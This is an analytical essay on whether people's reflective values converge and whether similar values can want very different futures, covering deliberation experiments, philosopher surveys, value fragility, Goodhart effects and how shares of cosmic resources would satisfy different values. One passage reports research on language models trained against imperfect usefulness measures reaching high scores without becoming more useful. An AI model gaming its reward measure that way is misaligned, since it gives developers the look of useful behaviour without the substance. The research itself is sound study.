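People come closer to reflection when they have good information and time to argue. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an experiment in which 526 registered American voters met in Dallas in September 2019. They received briefing materials checked by experts with opposing views, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the event, they privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people rated the same proposals without deliberating.

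Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised between the parties. The table gives average ratings before and after the weekend for five of these. Because of rounding, a gap may differ slightly from the difference between the two averages.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep protecting people who came illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
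| Require zero-emission vehicles | 6.9 → 6.1 | 3.3 → 3.2 | 3.7 → 2.9 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.1 → 3.3 |

Both parties became more welcoming to refugees, and the gap between them narrowed because Republicans moved further. On vehicles, Democrats accounted for nearly all of the change. The gap did not narrow on the Green New Deal or on oil and gas, where the small increases could be due to chance.

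Stanford News (2021) reported, from an earlier version of the paper, that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 polarised proposals, significantly on 19. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* claims significant depolarisation on all 26, which is hard to reconcile with the party averages on the Green New Deal. Voters who started at 0 or 10 did move closer together on that proposal. But someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so a group chosen for its extreme answers will usually look more moderate the second time, even if nobody in it has been persuaded. A comparison with the control group can separate this effect from real changes of opinion. When Fishkin and colleagues made that comparison, almost all the changes on immigration held up.

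It is less clear whether the new opinions lasted. A discussion question in PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) assumes that participants eventually returned to their old views, but Persuasion reports that they voted a year later in line with the preferences they had at the end of the weekend. If the old views did return, participants may have forgotten good arguments, or a friendly group may have stopped influencing them. Their values on reflection would keep what they had learned from the arguments, but not what they had adopted only because they wanted to get along.

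All the proposals were also about means rather than ends. A Republican who stopped wanting to cut refugee numbers may have learned something about refugees, or may have come to care more about them. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News that participants had developed empathy, which suggests that some did come to care more. Fishkin and colleagues add that in earlier experiments of this kind, people who received only information barely changed their opinions. But people also exchange facts when they talk, so those who changed their opinions after conversation could still have done so because their beliefs about the facts changed.

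### People who reflect for a living

Academic philosophers have spent years on questions that most people consider only briefly. In late 2020, a long questionnaire asked them about their views, and 1,785 completed it, 23 per cent of those invited. Nearly half were American, and most worked in the analytic tradition that dominates English-speaking universities.

Respondents often agreed on practical questions. Of those who gave a view, 82 per cent thought first-trimester abortion permissible and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. They agreed much less about moral theory. Thirty-seven per cent chose virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32 per cent chose deontology (which starts from duties), and 31 per cent chose consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). Some chose more than one. This split is weaker evidence for premise 1 than it looks, because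 a deontologist and a consequentialist can disagree about whether to kill one person to save five and still want the same future.

Anna and Ben's quarrel is closer to a question about the *experience machine*, an imaginary device that gives its user any experiences they like and makes them seem real. Thirteen per cent of the philosophers would enter it and 77 per cent would refuse. Two of them picked at random would include one who would enter and one who would refuse about one time in five. They also disagreed about uploading, in which a digital copy replaces a person's brain. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered that question, 54 per cent thought the person would die and 28 per cent that the person would survive. The first group could see a future in which everyone uploads as one in which everyone has died.

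These answers don't show what people want for the universe. A philosopher might refuse the machine because she has children to look after, or because she sees contact with reality as an ideal for her own life but would not impose it on anyone else. Philosophers can also build careers by defending distinctive positions, which may prolong some disagreements.

The philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020 changed little as a group. Most views gained or lost less than two points, although virtue ethics gained about four and consequentialism lost about four. These are net changes, so any two philosophers who swapped sides would cancel out.

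Individual judgments can be unstable even when group totals are stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One set of problems described a disaster that would kill hundreds of people unless someone acted. Participants could save some of them for certain or gamble on saving them all. When the options mentioned how many people would die, 79 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when equivalent options mentioned how many would be saved. The figures for the other participants were 83 and 43 per cent.

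The order of questions also affected participants' answers. Participants judged whether it was wrong to divert a runaway boxcar so that it killed one person instead of five, and whether it was wrong to push someone into its path to save the five. The two acts were rated equally good or bad by 24 per cent of those who read about diverting first and 45 per cent of those who read about pushing first. Philosophers who specialised in ethics, or who said they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected than other philosophers.

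Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to think carefully and consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, typically a minute to a minute and a half per case, but the order and wording of the cases affected their answers no less. Views on general principles were steadier, and philosophers were about equally likely to say that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, whichever case they had read first. In an earlier experiment, however, the order of the cases had affected philosophers' answers to that question.

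Some of the disagreement among philosophers may therefore be noise. The results would look much the same if all of them rejected the experience machine but one in seven gave the wrong answer by mistake. This is unlikely, because most of them had probably known the thought experiment for years. But a change of wording shifted their choices about the disaster by 47 points, so a single answer is not enough to establish a settled value.

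Philosophers are still a long way from ideal reflection. The Forethought essay quotes Nick Bostrom, who compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs that can barely walk on their hind legs. If he is right, better thinkers might resolve disputes that philosophers have failed to settle for centuries, but they might also find new ones that humans haven't been able to recognize.

### Using AI to find common ground

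Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that mediates between people who disagree about social and political issues. Participants write down their opinions, and the system drafts a statement meant to express what they have in common. Participants then criticise the draft, and the system revises it. In experiments with 5,734 participants, people's views often moved towards a shared position.

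Participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Discussions with the AI mediator reduced disagreement, while discussions without a mediator did not. Tessler and colleagues found the same pattern in a nationally representative citizens' assembly.

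This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to settle political disputes, but it is weak evidence that people agree on ends. Tessler and colleagues designed the system to find common ground, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Anna and Ben could both sign a statement that the future should contain as many good lives as possible and still disagree about how to design a galaxy. The experiment also does not distinguish people who were persuaded by reasons from people who changed their views because they saw what most of the group thought. A mediator designed to expose disagreement, by asking what each person meant by a good life, might have left participants further apart.

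### A study that would say more

We can be fairly confident that people now disagree about some ends as well as about means, and that years of professional study do not remove the disagreement. The evidence about what they would value on reflection is weak. The philosophers' disagreements count slightly in favour of premise 1, and the shift in views after a single weekend counts slightly against it. Someone who began with even odds on the premise should stay close to even.

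A more informative study would ask about ends directly. Researchers could describe futures in which nobody is poor or ill and everyone is free, so that participants couldn't choose between them on those grounds. Each participant would design the best future they could, then rate other people's on a scale where 0 is an empty universe and 100 is their own design. Someone who rated a rival's future 95 would lose only 5 points if the rival won, even if the two designs looked very different. Participants would rate each future twice, some weeks apart and with different wording, to show how much of the disagreement was noise. They would answer in private, and anyone who thought it wrong to put a number on something sacred could say so.

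The participants would then reflect for several years. At the start, each would say which ways of reflecting they accept and which they would regard as manipulation, and the researchers would randomly assign them one of the ways they accepted. These would differ in whether people read the case for pleasure or the case against it first, whether they worked alone or in groups, and how their AI advisers were trained. If people who began far apart came to rate one another's futures highly however they had reflected, that would count heavily against premise 1. If they stayed far apart under every method, premise 1 would be much better supported. People who began with the same views might also end up far apart because they had different advisers. In that case, the choice of adviser would have influenced their final values more than their initial beliefs did.

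## Why similar values can want very different futures

Suppose Anna and Ben have finished reflecting and still disagree. How much this matters depends on the score out of 100 that each would give the other's best future. According to premise 2, that score is normally close to 0.

Value fragility, the general claim behind the premise, is that when two agents' values differ slightly on reflection, a future intensely optimised for one agent's values will usually be worth little by the other's. Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for this claim sets no limit on how small the difference can be or who the agents are.

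Value fragility and convergence are independent, so value could be fragile even if all people ended up with the same values on reflection. If it were, a small mistake in a machine's values would still be a serious danger, even though people would have nothing to fear from one another's reflective values.

### Agreeing about ordinary cases

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) made the idea well known. He imagined a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care what they are about, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys the discoveries. Yudkowsky wasn't sure such a mind is possible. He thought any one of these omissions would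 leave the future with almost no value, but he did not claim that every omission would.

Anna is human, and she would be happy with the first two futures. She and Ben still agree about nearly everything in daily life, partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Another reason, according to the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, is that people built their moral theories to fit the same familiar cases. People would long ago have abandoned any theory that implied they should steal from the poor. But theories with the same implications for theft and charity can have very different implications elsewhere. Alexander suggests that a utilitarian who went far enough would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer would have everyone sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories to train lines in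 the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then end on opposite sides of the map.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, including *No Easy Eutopia* with Moorhouse) describes the same pattern in theories of wellbeing. Some philosophers think a life goes well if it contains good experiences, some add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and others think it goes well if you get what you want. At present, all of them can help people by giving them money, education or health care. Someone who could design new minds could give them just one of the three things these theories value: good experiences, goods such as knowledge and friendship, or getting what they want.

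Two people's scores can agree closely when there is little of a good and differ widely when there is a lot of it. If x is the amount of the good, one person might score the world at x and another at x − x²/1000. When x is between 0 and 10, their scores differ by at most 0.1. When x is 1,000, the first person's score is 1,000 and the second's is 0. The second person would rather have none of the good than more than 1,000 of it.

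Carlsmith's example of such a pair is a classical utilitarian, like Anna, and a negative utilitarian, who wants as little suffering as possible and gives pleasure no weight. Both favour anaesthetics and vaccines. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian might prefer to leave it empty.

The classical utilitarian and the negative utilitarian would not lose equally from each other's victory. An empty universe is a total loss for the classical utilitarian, but a universe of bliss with no suffering is as good as any the negative utilitarian could ask for. The classical utilitarian's victory becomes a problem for the negative utilitarian if preventing suffering means giving up pleasure. Suppose the classical utilitarian creates a trillion trillion lives and lets one in a million be miserable, because preventing those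 last cases would sacrifice more pleasure than it was worth. The classical utilitarian would regard the resulting billion billion miserable lives as a small flaw, while the negative utilitarian would regard them as the worst catastrophe in history.

People who mainly value avoiding bad things are therefore an exception to the usual form of value fragility. A random universe of rocks or paperclips suits them well, provided nobody in it suffers. Their values are fragile only in futures that contain many minds, but most of their human rivals would want to build such futures.

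### From ordinary options to extreme ones

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. *Extremal Goodhart* applies this idea to extreme options. Among wild fruits, for example, sweetness is a good sign of ripeness and nourishment. But anyone who searched all possible chemicals for the sweetest would find an artificial sweetener with almost no food value.

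As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument for value fragility, the scores A and B give to the few options people normally choose between may be correlated, but the correlation disappears in the vastly larger set that B then searches. B's favourite future is therefore no better by A's standards than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth roughly nothing to most people. Carlsmith notes that the argument is far from conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation would disappear.

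Whether people with slightly different values can want very different futures depends on what "slightly different" means. Suppose Anna and Clara, her fellow classical utilitarian, score every possible future from 0 to 100, and their scores never differ by more than 5. Anna gives her own favourite 100, so Clara must give it at least 95. Clara scores her own favourite at least as high, so Anna must give it at least 90. This is true however many futures Clara searches. Clara's victory can be a disaster for Anna only if they score some futures very differently, even if they agree closely about all the familiar ones.

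Now suppose that Anna's and Clara's scores can differ by any amount but have a correlation of 0.9. They each score a million futures drawn at random, and their scores are *jointly normal*, which means that each set of scores follows a bell curve and the relation between them is the same at the extremes as in the middle. Scores are measured in standard deviations from the average future. Each woman can expect her favourite future to score about 4.9 on her own scale. On average, Anna's score for a future is 0.9 times Clara's, so Anna can expect Clara's favourite to score 0.9 × 4.9, or about 4.4, which is 90 per cent of what she would get from her own. The proportion would still be 90 per cent if they searched a trillion futures.

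An imperfect correlation is therefore not enough to destroy value, even under intense optimisation. But the calculation assumes that the correlation holds among extreme futures as well as ordinary ones, and anyone who believes in extremal Goodhart will reject that assumption. It could fail in at least two ways. Clara might not care at all about something Anna considers essential, or she might value a few rare futures far more than the rest.

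### Leaving something out

Ben and Anna illustrate the first possibility. Suppose society has 10 units of resources to divide between pleasure (x) and contact with reality (y). Anna scores a future at x. Ben scores it at x times y, because he thinks neither is worth much without the other.

| | Pleasure (x) | Contact with reality (y) | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poor society | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
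| A richer one | 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Anna goes on optimising | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Anna's best future | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben's best future | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

While society is getting richer, Anna can increase pleasure without reducing anything else. Ben is glad that she does, and they would vote the same way. Once society is using all 10 units, Anna can add pleasure only by taking resources from contact with reality. She takes all of them, and Ben's score falls from 16 to 0. Anna would lose only half of her best score if Ben won, so the stakes are again unequal.

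Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this in 2020. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine pursues a goal that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. If the machine keeps optimising, it eventually pushes every attribute left out of its goal to the lowest level possible. They also worked out the conditions under which this makes the person's situation arbitrarily bad. The person can do better by revising the machine's goal along the way, but someone who has permanently lost a contest has no such way to revise the winner's goal.

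How much Ben loses when y falls to zero depends on how he combines the two goods. In the table he multiplies them, so Anna's best future is worth nothing to him. If he added them instead, her best future would score 10, the highest score available. If he added their square roots, so that each extra unit of a good mattered less than the one before, it would be worth about 71 per cent of his best future. A human rival can therefore ruin the future for Ben in this way only by ignoring something that Ben thinks is necessary for anything else to have value.

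Differences of emphasis are much less dangerous. Suppose Anna does care about contact with reality, but gives it a weight of only w and gives pleasure a weight of 1 − w. If she maximises x to the power 1 − w times y to the power w, she will spend a fraction w of the resources on contact. Ben then values her best future at 4w(1 − w) times his own best. He loses nearly everything only when Anna's weight on contact is close to zero. He gets 75 per cent of what he could have had if her weight is 25 per cent, 36 per cent if it is 10 per cent, and 4 per cent if it is 1 per cent.

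This supports an objection Carlsmith cites from the AI researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular ways of being slightly different. Each removes a whole value and leaves the rest alone, so they tell us little about somebody with all the usual values in slightly unusual proportions. Most differences between people may be differences of proportion. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. He added that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few qualities, all of which almost every human has.

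But people can have a quality without valuing it on reflection. Anna gets bored like anyone else, but she regards boredom as a defect and would remove it from the minds she creates. Carlsmith also knows a few people who think consciousness matters much less to ethics than Yudkowsky thinks it does. Grace's objection is a good reason to doubt that fragility applies to most pairs of people, but it doesn't help Ben if the winner would leave out something he thinks essential.

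### Rare futures that one person loves

The second possibility is that Clara values everything Anna does but is also wildly enthusiastic about a few rare futures. Anna's score for a future, s, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Clara's score is s + e, where e is her own enthusiasm, which is independent of s. Suppose first that e also follows a bell curve, with a variance of 0.75. The correlation between their scores is then 1/√1.75, or about 0.76, so Anna can expect Clara's favourite future to be worth about 76 per cent as much to her as her own favourite.

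Suppose the variance and the correlation stay the same, but e has a *heavy tail*, meaning that enormous values are rare but not negligible. Let the chance that e exceeds any number z above 1 be 1/z³. Then e is below 2 seven times out of eight, but among a million futures the largest e will probably exceed 100, while Anna's s hardly ever gets above 5 or 6. Clara will therefore nearly always choose a future with a very large e, whatever Anna thinks of it. Anna can expect a score of about 0.04, less than 1 per cent of her own best. The correlation was 0.76 in both cases, so a correlation measured over all futures doesn't determine how much she stands to lose.

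Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved related results in 2024 about training language models. Developers often train a model to score highly on an imperfect measure of usefulness, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. If the measure's errors have heavy tails, a model can achieve arbitrarily high scores without becoming more useful, even with the penalty. The researchers call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors have light tails and are independent of real usefulness, weakening the penalty allows usefulness to rise without limit. The measures the researchers examined seemed to have light tails.

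It is much harder to tell which case describes differences between people's values. MacAskill and Moorhouse give some reasons to think value itself has a heavy tail. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt he meant this literally, but in one survey over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds very different from ours might experience a far wider range of intensity.

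But a heavy tail in the goods that two people both value is good for them both. If Anna's s had the same heavy-tailed distribution as Clara's e, about half the time Clara's favourite would be a future that both of them found extraordinary. Anna could then expect roughly 63 per cent of her own best. The danger comes from heavy tails in what one of them values and the other doesn't. Clara's passion for one exact kind of insight might be an example, if Anna sees nothing special in it.

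Clara could also choose not to optimise so hard. Suppose that, in the heavy-tailed example, she picks a future at random from the top 1 per cent by her own scores instead of taking the very best. Anna's expected score then rises from 0.04 to about 0.8, but Clara's falls from over 100 to about 7. Such restraint is called *mild optimisation*, and some AI researchers have hoped to design machines that practise it. It helps Anna most in the case where it lowers Clara's score most, so Clara would need a reason to choose it other than the futures themselves.

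### Value as a product of many factors

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a future could be free, rich and happy and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. They suggest that the value of the future may be the product of many factors, so doing badly on one could lose most of the value. A society could get almost everything right but mistreat its digital minds, create the wrong number of people, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. If six factors scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average would be 0.78, but their product would be only 0.02.

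They also consider futures whose value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. Only about one future in a thousand scores above 0.48.

These figures apply when nobody steers the future very hard towards the best outcome. In a contest between Anna and Ben, the winner does steer, and would improve any factor they both care about. If they agree on four of the five factors, and the winner gets those four right while the fifth falls at random, the loser can expect half of the best possible value. With three factors in dispute, the loser can expect an eighth. The loser does even worse if the winner has a reason to push a disputed factor to zero, as Anna does with contact with reality. So the product model supports premise 2 only for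 people who disagree about several factors, or about one that the winner would sacrifice.

The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, since a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because two of them would multiply to a positive number, and a future with two horrors would count as good. Yet even when two people care only about how well lives go, one can give a negative score to the future the other wants.

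Two people who would both support every measure that makes existing people better off can still disagree about which population to create. Suppose the available resources can support either 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 2 each or 100 people with a wellbeing of 15 each. The first person wants the greatest total wellbeing, so they choose the larger population, which has 2,000 units against 1,500. The second holds what philosophers call a *critical-level* view and thinks that a new life improves the world only by the amount its wellbeing exceeds 3. On that view, the smaller population is worth 100 × 12, or 1,200, and the larger is worth 1,000 × (−1), or −1,000. The second person would therefore lose 2,200 if the first got their way, compared with 1,200 if a machine left the universe lifeless.

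People whose goals are easy to satisfy seem to be safe from this problem. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be content with a machine that makes as many as possible, though the machine would get almost nothing if that person won. Similarly, a person with saturating values may get all they want from a small part of a rival's future, if the rival happens to build that part or is willing to leave it alone.

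But someone who needs few resources to achieve most of the good they value may still have little tolerance for bad things. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a person for whom one flourishing solar system achieves most of the good there could ever be, but who adds up suffering separately and sets no limit on how much it can count. If a civilisation spread across the roughly 10²² stars that humanity could reach and devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to something bad, it would create a solar system's worth of badness. For this person, that would be enough to keep the future from being even half as good as it could be. They could therefore go from very easy to almost impossible to satisfy as civilisation grows.

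### Caring what the other person wants

Values can also fail to be fragile because the winner cares about the loser. Suppose Anna wins against Dan, who mainly wants his town to carry on living as it does now. A millionth of the resources would satisfy half of what he wants. If he gets a share s, his satisfaction is s/(s + 0.000001). Anna gives a weight of 99 per cent to her own project, which improves in proportion to the resources she keeps, and 1 per cent to Dan's satisfaction. She therefore chooses s to maximise

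0.99(1 − s) + 0.01 × s/(s + 0.000001).

Anna's best choice is to give Dan about one ten-thousandth of everything, which leaves him 99 per cent satisfied and reduces her project by 0.01 per cent. If she didn't care about him at all, she would give him nothing, so even a very small concern turns a total loss for Dan into an almost perfect outcome. But if the weight she put on his satisfaction were below about one in a million, she would still give him nothing, because she would lose more from giving up even the first small amount of resources than she would gain from his satisfaction.

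If Ben's satisfaction rises only in proportion to his share, s, Anna maximises 0.99(1 − s) + 0.01s, which is highest when s is zero. A weight of 1 per cent then gets him nothing, and he would need a weight of more than half. For Ben to get a future he values, Anna also has to care about what he himself wants on reflection. If she cares only about his welfare as she understands it, she may offer him a galaxy of endless bliss when he would prefer something else.

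Carlsmith guesses that a great many people would do far better than paperclips. He doesn't argue for this at length, but it is a reasonable guess, because so many people share the values that Yudkowsky thought essential and care at least a little about what others want. But "far better than paperclips" is a low standard. If Anna gives 20 out of 100 to the future that a rival would build, the rival has met that standard, yet she still stands to gain 80 points by defeating them.

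## How much a share of the future is worth

If Anna and this rival divided the resources, she might get most of those 80 points without a fight, or hardly any, depending on how the value of a share grows with its size. Premise 3, that a share would leave people like her unsatisfied, depends on the same thing.

In what follows, s is the fraction of all resources that someone controls, and controlling everything is worth about 100 to them. To a person with linear values, a share is worth 100s. To a person with saturating values, the worth of a share rises steeply and then levels off, as in the formula 100s/(s + 0.0001). A person with *threshold values* gets nothing from a share until it reaches a certain size, and then gets the full 100. For example, they might want to build one enormous computer that needs 60 per cent of all reachable matter and is useless until finished. The table compares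 a guaranteed share with a fair coin flip in which the winner takes everything and the loser gets nothing.

| Values | 1% for certain | 50% for certain | Coin flip for everything | Smallest certain share as good as the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | 99 | 99.98 | 50 | 0.01% |
| Linear | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Threshold at 60% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 60% |

The person with saturating values would take one ten-thousandth of the resources over the coin flip. If offered 1 per cent, they should refuse any gamble with less than about a 99 per cent chance of winning. Anna, whose values are linear, is indifferent between half and the flip, so even a small loss from fighting would make her prefer the half. The person with the threshold prefers the flip to half. Two rivals who each need 60 per cent cannot both have it, but they could toss a coin instead of fighting if each trusted the other to accept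 the result.

If eight billion people divided the roughly 10²² stars within humanity's reach equally, each would get more than a trillion, but that is only one eight-billionth of what Anna wants. Nobody has measured how many people are like her. We can't infer it from how few of us would stake our house on a coin flip for two houses, since that shows only that one house is nearly enough.

### What very rich people buy last

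People's present caution with money might not last, because great wealth changes what they spend it on. William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor give an example in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026). A person gets √x units of value from spending x dollars on basics such as food and shelter, and 0.025y units from spending y dollars on simulated copies of themselves. The first dollars are much better spent on basics, but the value of one more dollar of basics is 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. Every dollar after that goes on copies. Someone with $10,000 therefore spends $400 on basics and the other 96 per cent on copies, and someone with $100 trillion still spends only $400 on basics.

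In a civilisation millions of times richer than ours, then, most resources would go to the desires that saturate last. Some people find this encouraging, because selfish desires seem to saturate quickly and the desire to do good seems to saturate slowly or never. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree about where most resources would go but doubt that the last desire to saturate will be altruistic. A selfish person could think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or keep building shrines to themselves. Others might devote everything to an ideology they have never examined.

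MacAskill and Moorhouse treat billionaires' giving today as a weak sign that more wealth will not bring proportionally more altruism. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 per cent, they could give away $800 billion a year without touching their capital, but MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that they give around $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. The sign is weak partly because some billionaires plan to give later, and because giving away shares can mean giving up control of a company.

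A settlement may be no easier to reach if the want that remains after people satisfy their others is altruistic. Two altruists with linear values and different ideas of the good would want each other's galaxies as much as two egoists with linear values would. A selfish person who wants one comfortable life is much easier to settle with. Carlsmith doubts that we can count on selfish and partial wants to saturate, so that impartial ones determine what people do. He also asks why, if saturation makes people safe for one another, developers couldn't give an AI saturating values too.

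How a person spends most of their wealth is also a poor guide to whether a share would satisfy them. Suppose Dan can get up to 99 points from his town carrying on as it is, which takes very few resources, and up to 1 point from a collection of galaxies, in proportion to how many he owns. If he owned the universe, he would spend almost all of it on the collection, but 1 per cent of the universe would give him about 99 of his 100 possible points. By contrast, the person who buys copies gets 240 of their 260 units of value from copies on a budget of $10,000, and halving the budget leaves them with only 52 per cent of what they had. Premise 3 therefore depends on how much value the slowest-saturating want would add if someone spent the whole universe on it.

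MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor also expect people with saturating values to sell most of their claims. They would rather have secure resources near Earth than a gamble on distant galaxies that aliens may already occupy, while people with linear values would take the gamble if the odds were good. If so, people with linear values, who are the least satisfied by a share, would end up with most of the universe.

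### If near-copies add less and less

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill rejects the reasoning, common among people with linear values, that if one blissful life is good, an identical second one must be just as good. The paper presents a theory he is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He compares a world of very good and very different lives with a world of the same size in which everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first. He thinks the varied world is better, although nearly every standard theory implies the opposite. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its happiest member would improve it and give it exactly the same wellbeing levels as the world of copies. Anyone who judges worlds by wellbeing levels alone must therefore rank the world of copies above the original varied world.

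On MacAskill's view, an experience adds less value the more similar experiences there already are. He pictures the possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel in the dark, where each good experience sends current to the lamps over its own colour and the neighbouring colours. Extra current adds less brightness the brighter a colour already is. In his simplified version, there are nine kinds of experience in a three-by-three grid, and a cell that receives x units of current adds x/(x + 1) to the total value, which is always below 1. Copies of a single experience can reach six cells at most, so their total value stays below 6, while the value of a varied world can approach 9.

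Suppose Mira accepts this view and would spread her resources evenly over the grid. If the whole universe would give each cell an amount X of current, half the universe gives her (X + 1)/(X + 2) of the value of the whole. When X is 100, half the universe is worth 99 per cent of the whole to her. When X is 0.01, it is worth barely more than 50 per cent. So a limit on value makes Mira content with a share only if the universe is large enough to bring her near the limit.

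MacAskill wants the view to match simple addition in ordinary cases, so he suggests that getting halfway to the limit for one kind of experience might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. He also thinks a nearly perfect world would need trillions of trillions of different kinds. Taken literally, and ignoring overlap between kinds, these figures imply about 10⁶⁰ experiences, or 10³⁸ for every star within reach. Unless a star can support that many, Mira's values are close to linear over everything she could compete for.

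Mira does have one advantage over Anna if they divide the future. If Anna fills her share with copies of one perfect hour, Mira can use her own share for the experiences Anna leaves out. In the nine-cell version, Anna's copies light six cells, so Mira needs only a share large enough to light the other three.

### Goods that many people value a little

A share of the future can be worth far more when the owners coordinate, even if they have linear values, which seem to make every division disappointing. In the main example of MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations. If they act separately, they all make copies, and each gets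 1 unit of value. If they all agree to build civilisations, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth of a unit apiece, or 1,000 units in total.

The civilisations are a *moral public good*, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons and that benefits them all, whoever provides it. Sole control of all million galaxies would be worth a million units, since the winner could fill them with copies. A gamble for sole control at fair odds of one in a million is therefore worth 1 unit, the same as keeping one galaxy. The agreement is worth 1,000 units, so a person would need better than one chance in a thousand of defeating everybody else to prefer the gamble.

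The agreement is much less useful to two rivals. If Anna and another person with these preferences both switched to the shared good, each would get 0.002 units instead of 1. Switching leaves each person better off only if the number of people, multiplied by how much each values the shared good relative to their private one, is greater than 1. Two rivals would each have to value the shared good more than half as much as their own project. Moral public goods therefore help least in a contest between two or three powers, unless each power answers to a great many people.

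MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor also extend the example about basics and copies to a case with $100 trillion and ten billion people, each of whom values their own copies five billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost everything | nothing |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
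| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

When people act together, each dollar a person gives brings ten billion dollars of the shared good, so giving a dollar is worth twice as much to them as spending it on copies. But everyone would prefer the others to pay. A contract that requires all ten billion signatures fails if one person refuses, and if it requires only 90 per cent, each person may be tempted to leave it to the rest. With advanced technology, people might even alter their own values so that they no longer cared about the shared good and nobody would ask them to contribute. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor therefore favour spreading power widely under a government that can tax.

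They admit that the result depends on people's preferences. Many people now seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does, so coordination would not make them give more. People may also agree on the wrong things, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, or agree in blocs. A nationalist who cares a hundred times more about the nation than about humanity would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people. Such shared values could strengthen each side of a conflict without giving the two sides anything in common.

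### Wants that no border can satisfy

Dividing resources can fail to satisfy people with *positional* wants, who care about having more than others, such as more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival. If two people both want the most, an equal split leaves both dissatisfied, however large their shares are. It helps if they want to be first at different things.

*Meddling preferences* are preferences about what other people do with what is rightly theirs. Suppose Dan's neighbour would fill any territory he controls with minds that do nothing but suffer. Dan values his own victory at 100 and his neighbour's victory at −200. Half the universe is more than enough for Dan's town, so he gets the full 100 from his own side of the border. If his horror is proportional to the amount of suffering, his neighbour's half subtracts 100, and the division is worth 0. A coin flip between victory and defeat is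 worth −50. Dan should accept the division even though he hates it, because defeat would double the suffering.

Suppose that, for Dan, any such suffering is as bad as a universe full of it. The division is then worth −100 to him (100 − 200), so he would rather gamble on victory if his chance of winning is better than one in three. Horror at cruelty may well grow with the number of victims, but horror at sacrilege may not depend on scale, since a believer can find the destruction of one holy place as intolerable as the destruction of ten.

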